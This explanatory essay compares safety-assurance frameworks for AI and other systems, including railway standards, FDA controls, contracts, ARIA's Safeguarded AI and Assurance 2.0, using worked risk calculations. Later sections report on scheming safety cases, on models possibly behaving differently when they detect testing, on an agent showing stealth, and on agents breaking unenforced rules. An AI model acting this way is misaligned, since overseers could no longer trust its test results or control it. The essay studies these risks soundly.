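A proof checker will catch a bad proof written by an AI system, but no similar program can confirm that a world model matches the world. Ammann accepts this and writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. The tank's model fits on one line, yet it contained a hidden false assumption. AI agents could write models thousands of lines long, and auditors would face the same problem as the hospital with 5,138 candidate requirements for its medical agent. Ammann wants tools that direct people to the assumptions that matter most, but developing them is part of the research. She also lists as an open problem how a regulator could be sure that a proof is about the system actually installed.

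For cybersecurity, ARIA plans to look for false assumptions by attacking the finished product. Its call for proposals states that a specification or a list of possible attacks may be incomplete, and that trusted components may fail in use. An independent "red team" will therefore watch the blue teams' work and try to break each system. Every eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

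A successful attack would reveal a false assumption, which the blue team could then correct. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because real attackers have more than a week. The proofs also leave out deception of staff, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the purely technical attacks its proofs address. The first teams were due to start in September 2026, but at the beginning of December ARIA had not announced them.

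## What the cases share and where they differ

Here are the answers to the four questions for all eight cases.

| Case | Fixed for all uses | Left to the application | Who checks, and against what | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety and railway signalling | Life cycle, reliability levels, techniques; for railways, also generic safety cases | Demand rate, tolerable accident rate, meeting the application conditions | Independent assessors, against requirements and stated conditions | Over 25 years of use, but large gaps for trained models |
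| AMLAS | Six stages, with an argument pattern for each | Hazards, targets, data, tests | No fixed body; SMIRK had academic reviewers but no outside assessor | SMIRK's results broke one of its own written limits |
| STPA | Four steps and a set of questions | Losses, control diagram, scenarios, requirements | Other analysts, who can check that nobody skipped a question | Recurring problems in three systems, with no accident record to compare |
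| US medical devices | Special controls for each category of device | Performance figures, patients, equipment | The FDA, against the controls and an earlier device | More than 1,600 AI devices, few of them tested on patient outcomes |
| European law | Seven articles in the AI Act; EASA's general objectives | The meaning of "appropriate" | Often the provider itself; EASA for aircraft | The EU postponed its requirements, and EASA's domain rules are late |
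| NIST and rules for agents | Four functions and their outcomes | Risk tolerance and the rules for each agent | Staff or outsiders, voluntarily; a program can check some rules | Little evidence about the framework; enforcement stopped the violations it covered |
| General-purpose models | A claim that catastrophe is unlikely in any use | Harms specific to a product | Invited reviewers, who cannot withhold approval | Reviewers accepted some conclusions but little of the reasoning |
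| Safeguarded AI | A planned modelling language and proof checker | World model, specification, acceptable risk | A program checks proofs; people audit the assumptions | ARIA changed course, and nobody has yet shown one foundation serving several fields |

None of these frameworks sets a single level of acceptable harm for all uses. IEC 61508 still has no such figure after decades, because the acceptable level depends on the application. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for the same gap in the newer frameworks.

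How strict the checking is has little to do with how precise the general text is. The FDA's rule for retinal software sets no minimum accuracy, but FDA reviewers can refuse a device. The booking agent's rule about flown tickets is exact, but no authority requires an airline to adopt it.

### Four things a framework can share

STPA, NIST's framework and the IEC life cycle mainly share a procedure. Two teams can follow every step and reach opposite conclusions, so an assessor who confirms that a team took the steps learns little about the system. The procedure is also vague about how deep the work has to go, such as how many scenarios are enough.

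AMLAS and the safety-case templates share an argument with a clear structure, but developers can fill in its blanks with almost anything. SMIRK's developers could enter a borrowed target of 93%, and developers using a template can enter a risk score without defining what it measures.

The FDA's special controls and the AI Act's seven articles set requirements that different products share. Any vagueness in these requirements usually comes from a single word, such as "appropriate", or from a missing threshold.

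An axle counter with a generic safety case is a shared component already shown to work under stated conditions. The maker's promise can be exact, but the list of conditions may be incomplete. Both the motor supplier who never thought about towing and the modeller who assumed that the tank's sensor was always right had this problem.

Each kind of vagueness needs a different fix. A sector committee can make "appropriate accuracy" precise by choosing a metric and a number. Setting a number would not help the motor supplier, who needs someone to look for missing conditions.

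### If the assumptions hold, the guarantee follows

All four kinds of sharing can support a general result of the form "if assumptions *A* hold, guarantee *G* follows." Anyone using the result in an application must also show that the application's context satisfies *A* and that *G* is enough for its safety need.

Computer scientists call the pair (*A*, *G*) a contract. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies the idea to safety cases. Under this approach, a component's developers argue that it delivers *G* whenever *A* holds, which they can do without knowing the rest of the system. A separate argument shows that the component's surroundings satisfy *A*.

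Suppose a supplier sells a pedestrian detector with this contract (all the figures are invented):

- *Assumptions:* daylight, a clean lens and a speed of at most 50 km/h.
- *Guarantee:* the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are in the vehicle's path.

Three operators want to use it. Each can tolerate 0.05 collisions a year, or one in 20 years, and has an attendant who brakes in time in 99 of every 100 cases the detector misses.

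| Operator | Pedestrians in the path each year | Does the context satisfy the assumptions? | Highest expected collisions a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus shuttle, daytime | 2,000 | Yes | 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.02 | The argument holds |
| City bus, daytime | 20,000 | Yes | 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.2 | The guarantee is too weak |
| Delivery van, until 10 pm | 2,000 | No | Unknown | The guarantee doesn't apply |

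The bus and the van fail for different reasons. The bus operator could add another protection or buy a better detector. The van operator could stop work at dusk or ask the supplier for evidence about night driving. The detector may work well at night, but the contract gives no reason to believe that it does.

Suppose the supplier wants to sell to all three and drops the assumption of daylight. In tests, the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians at night, so the supplier can guarantee a miss rate no better than 1 in 100 across all permitted conditions. For the shuttle, this allows up to 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2 collisions a year, four times the limit. The shuttle still runs only by day with the same detector, but the guarantee is now too weak to support its safety argument.

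This trade-off is unavoidable for a fixed component, because covering more conditions can worsen its worst case or leave it unchanged, but can't improve it. McGeorge and Glomsrud write that a contract with fewer constraints on the environment or a stronger guarantee needs a more capable component. A framework meant for any context makes hardly any assumptions, so its guarantee is usually weak.

The supplier could avoid much of the loss by offering separate contracts for day and night. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method like this, which combines a contract for each situation into an overall guarantee. If 90% of the van's encounters happen by day, its average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or about 1 in 530. This result also depends on the 90% assumption, which the van's logs could show to be false.

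The calculation can also start from the tolerable harm and give the highest miss rate the detector can have. The shuttle's detector may miss at most 0.05 ÷ (2,000 × 0.01) = 0.0025 of pedestrians, or 1 in 400, and the bus's may miss at most 1 in 4,000. *Pacti* (2023), a method for calculating with contracts, does this for a car that must respond to pedestrians, deriving the required detection rates from the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the car's controllers.

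None of this shows that a neural network meets its guarantee. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes contracts for camera systems that let engineers prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof assumes that the network meets its contract, and engineers can check that assumption only by comparing the network's inputs and outputs.

Contracts also give no insight into how a system behaves. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave it to experts in each field to confirm that the list of assumptions is complete. They borrow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between what good arguments share in every field and what depends on the field. The layout of the contracts is the same for a ship and a car, and software could generate it, but the reasons for believing a particular guarantee are harder to automate.

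### When reuse pays

Suppose a general foundation costs *F* to build, adapting it to one application costs *r*, and a separate analysis from scratch costs *b*. For *n* applications, the shared route costs *F* + *nr* and the separate route costs *nb*. Reuse pays once *n* exceeds

*F* ÷ (*b* − *r*).

As an illustration, if the shared route costs 100 up front plus 4 per application, and the separate route costs 12 per application, the shared route's total cost is first lower at the thirteenth application (100 ÷ 8 = 12.5). After twenty applications, the shared route has cost 180 and the separate route 240.

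The work of adapting a general analysis to each case is easy to underestimate. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) shows that engineers who verify software with a program called a model checker need to justify trust in that program only once, but must argue again for each product that they checked the right property. If this repeated work took 8 units of effort instead of 4, reuse would save effort only after 25 applications, and at 12 units it would never save effort. A vague framework tends to have this problem because it is easy to write but leaves each user with most of the original analysis.

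Changes to the foundation also matter. Under McGeorge and Glomsrud's scheme, engineers can reuse the argument for an unchanged component as long as its assumptions stay the same. This suits an axle counter that stays in production for years. But if an AI developer replaces its model every few months and has to redo the foundation each time, it needs 13 applications for every version.

Reuse is most attractive when a few components form many combinations. A carmaker with five cameras, four detectors and three braking systems can build 60 different cars. It needs one argument for each of the 12 components, 20 for the pairings of camera and detector, and 12 for the pairings of detector and braking system. That is 44 smaller arguments instead of 60 complete ones, and a sixth camera would add only five more. The saving disappears if a hazard depends on all three components at once, because somebody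 has to examine every combination.

### One flaw in twenty places

The comparison depends on the risk of flaws as well as cost. Suppose there are 20 applications and each analysis has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. For simplicity, assume that separate analyses fail independently and that adapting a shared one adds no flaws.

| | 20 separate analyses | One shared analysis |
|---|---|---|
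| Expected number of flawed applications | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Chance that no application has a flaw | 0.98²⁰ = 67% | 98% |
| Chance that all 20 have a flaw | Practically zero | 2% |

Both routes give the same average number of flawed applications. The shared route is more likely to produce none, but it has a one-in-fifty chance of affecting all of them at once. There may be little reason to prefer either route if the applications are unrelated and each accident is small. But if the applications are 20 hospitals that take each other's patients in an emergency, a simultaneous failure is much worse than the same number of failures spread over the years.

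Sharing leaves more money for checking. At the illustrative costs above, 20 applications save 60 units. If spending the savings on a second review cut the chance of a flaw from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of flawed applications would fall to 0.1. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that a general-purpose tool should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application, since it will face more demands. The paper adds that such a tool also seems harder to assure.

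A shared flaw is also easier to correct if the owner knows who uses the component. One operator's accident can serve as a warning to the other 19. With separate analyses, each team may have to discover its own mistake.

Separate analyses are also less independent than the table assumes, because analysts with similar training tend to miss the same hazards. If 20 teams use the same language model to draft their hazard lists, all 20 analyses depend on that model, but nobody has assessed it as a shared dependency.

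*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) warns that minor risks may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. The campus shuttle could have 0.02 collisions a year, which its operator finds tolerable. If 10,000 operators made the same decision, there could be 200 a year. No operator's safety case would reveal this total, so somebody has to add up the risks across applications.

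### Starting from purpose and hazards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, object to much of the current work on AI because it starts from the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make a model trustworthy in itself, with "safe use of AI", which starts from the purpose of the whole system. Once engineers know that purpose, they can identify the hazards, decide how dependable the system must be, and design protections to match. They can't work out how dependable the system must be from general properties of the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

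The argument is that hazards depend on the system and surroundings in which software is used. A wrong altitude is dangerous because of the aircraft, the ground and the other traffic. For this reason, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own.

They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
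2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write the safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the overall safety case.

The developer of a general-purpose model has trouble with steps 1 to 5 because the application is unknown. Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult for everyone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure in step 7, and investigators have traced every accident caused by a system failure to step 5. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the safety requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

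Aviation's record is good evidence that knowledge of the application matters. It is weaker evidence that properties of the model matter less, because it comes from conventional software, which engineers know how to verify, whereas a neural network could meet a perfect set of requirements in testing and still fail in use.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the model as little as possible and putting independent checks around it. They concede that a self-driving car's check may itself need AI, in which case it would provide only weak assurance.

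Knowing a system's purpose also lets engineers remove hazards. An AI medical adviser never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its builders can stop it from requesting them from the underlying model. The model's developer can't assume this of every customer.

Comparing other frameworks with the eight steps also reveals gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby find only three of the steps in guaranteed safe AI, the approach behind ARIA's programme: a description of the environment, safety requirements and verification. Hazard analysis, the overall case and a check of the requirements are missing or only implicit. Someone doing a hazard analysis of the water tank would probably have asked what happens if the sensor freezes.

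### Reusable theories

Bloomfield and Rushby do want safety cases to reuse some material. Their method, Assurance 2.0, includes what they call theories. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a theory as a self-contained description of a method or subsystem, together with the argument for relying on it. Experts develop and review a theory once. A safety case can then refer to it, but must show that it suits the system in question. Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

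Statistical testing, for example, uses the same rule for a float switch, a booking agent and a hospital's record summariser. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each demand, it will pass *N* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule that after *N* demands without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3 ÷ *N*.

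| | Float switch | Booking agent | Record summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a failure | 6,000 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Failure rate the result supports | At most 1 in 2,000 | At most 1 in 20,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| What each user still has to show | Staged demands resemble real ones | Test requests resemble customers' requests | Test records resemble the ward's records |

Mathematicians need to check the formula only once, but its assumptions need checking in each setting where it is used. A nurse who has never seen the formula could point out that the test left out patients with long medical histories.

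Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, show how careless use of the theory can go wrong. The claim "the system passed *N* tests" could be true of a very unreliable system if nobody counted the failures in between. The evidence has to show *N* successes in a row and no failures. The method for judging the results also needs evidence that it works. If engineers validated it on the previous version of the system and the requirements have since changed, that validation may be worthless for the changed parts.

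Theories are a sensible middle way because they cover only what is general. The hospital decides from its own hazards whether 1 in 1,000 missing allergies is tolerable, then uses the theory of testing to calculate how many records it must test.

The approach has two practical weaknesses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit its context and change with it. A library of approved theories could encourage people to pick an argument without thinking about the system. Assurance 2.0 guards against this by requiring each user to justify the theory's assumptions, but a hurried team could treat that as paperwork too. Few people seem to use the method so far, which is the second weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as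 a way to gain confidence in a safety case.

### Trying both ideas on a general-purpose model

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that applied these ideas to a general-purpose model. The team invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, team members played the company's safety experts and decision-maker and tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

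The reuse failed at every part of the contract:

- *The assumptions did not hold.* DeepMind's case covers use inside Google and relies on Google's oversight of its staff and systems. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
- *The guarantee was too weak.* The reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of that, and to make injuries very unlikely.
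- *The result itself was in doubt.* DeepMind and outside reviewers had both identified weaknesses that nobody had resolved.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a control argument, since it depended on the surrounding oversight.

The team then started from RobotCorp's purpose. It limited the agent to product development, added monitoring of the generated code, and changed the robots so that they could cope with harmful code. The claim would cover only one version of the model, for three months. A new version would have to pass the checks again before it could add code to the product. The team still could not justify deployment, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence. Its draft also set a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it from anything.

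Starting from the purpose produced a much more useful analysis, but it took a lot of work for one imaginary customer. Millions of users might each have to do this work, which Barrett and colleagues call a major structural problem. They recommend that developers supply the conditions under which a claim holds, a description of how the model fails, and test results tied to a particular version. Suppliers of railway equipment and car components already provide similar information.

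AI developers are a long way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they state the assumptions behind their measures against loss of control, and ten scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind acknowledged that such assumptions are necessary but did not specify them for particular measures.

A more basic problem with reusable theories is that researchers have few that suit these models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind's case cited no external theories and supported part of its claim about stealth with little more than an analogy to human employees.

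The theory of statistical testing doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is reasonable for a float switch, but a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues list this possibility among the unresolved objections to the evidence in DeepMind's case. Without a theory that connects test results to behaviour in use, more tests of the same kind add little evidence of safety.

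Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is also less helpful for harms that aren't tied to a particular application, such as the use of a model to design a weapon. They suggest borrowing the nuclear industry's "design basis", a set of justified worst-case events that a plant must withstand, and examining a range of representative applications in detail. That would give a developer something definite to test, although they admit that a set that covers enough may be hard to find.

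They also argued in October 2025 that existential threats were remote because AI with human-level general intelligence was a long way off. That assumption looks much weaker now. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, pointed to the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They expect inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. A focus on purpose is still right for RobotCorp, but it can't replace the developer's argument about what the model might do outside any approved purpose.

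### What made a general framework checkable

The clearest successes came from writing down assumptions that someone else then had to address, as with the railway's application conditions. The car's supplier and the hospital's software maker can do the same. The approach failed where assumptions were never written down, so it works best alongside a hazard analysis by people who know the application.

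It also helped to set a limit before seeing the results. IDx-DR's trial could have failed, and SMIRK did fail one of its limits. But failing a limit doesn't mean much unless the limit is based on how much harm is tolerable. SMIRK's 93% limit was not based on a tolerable number of accidents, though it was just as easy to check.

Narrow scope made such limits easier to choose, but 20 of the 25 single-domain agent benchmarks still had no checkable rules for the agent as a whole. Broad rules can be checkable too. The theory of statistical testing applies to almost any system, and any office could follow EASA's suggestion that people either verify an AI tool's output or qualify the tool. Neither involves judging how much harm is acceptable. A general rule becomes vague mainly when it covers judgements that depend on context.

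Assessors with access to the evidence and the power to refuse approval had an advantage, but only if they asked for the right evidence. The FDA has both the access and the power, yet many of the AI devices it cleared had no reported clinical validation.

These comparisons have serious limits. Railway signalling has old standards, a narrow sector, strong legal backing and mostly conventional technology. All four could explain why its framework works, and eight cases are far too few to tell which of them do. Railway engineers have also had decades to correct their mistakes, while Safeguarded AI published its first plan in 2024.

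Failures are also more visible in some sectors than in others, so a short list of known failures is weaker evidence of safety for retinal software than for signals. The cases also differ in legal force. NIST's framework is voluntary, and careful companies may be more likely to adopt it, so a good safety record among its users could reflect their carefulness rather than the framework's effect.

Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these problems. Agents that broke rules when there was no enforcement could not break the same rules when they were enforced. SMIRK's team wrote both numerical and non-numerical requirements for one system, and an outsider could refute only the numerical ones. Each comparison is a small piece of evidence, but it holds the sector, the law and the technology constant, unlike a comparison between a railway and a language model.
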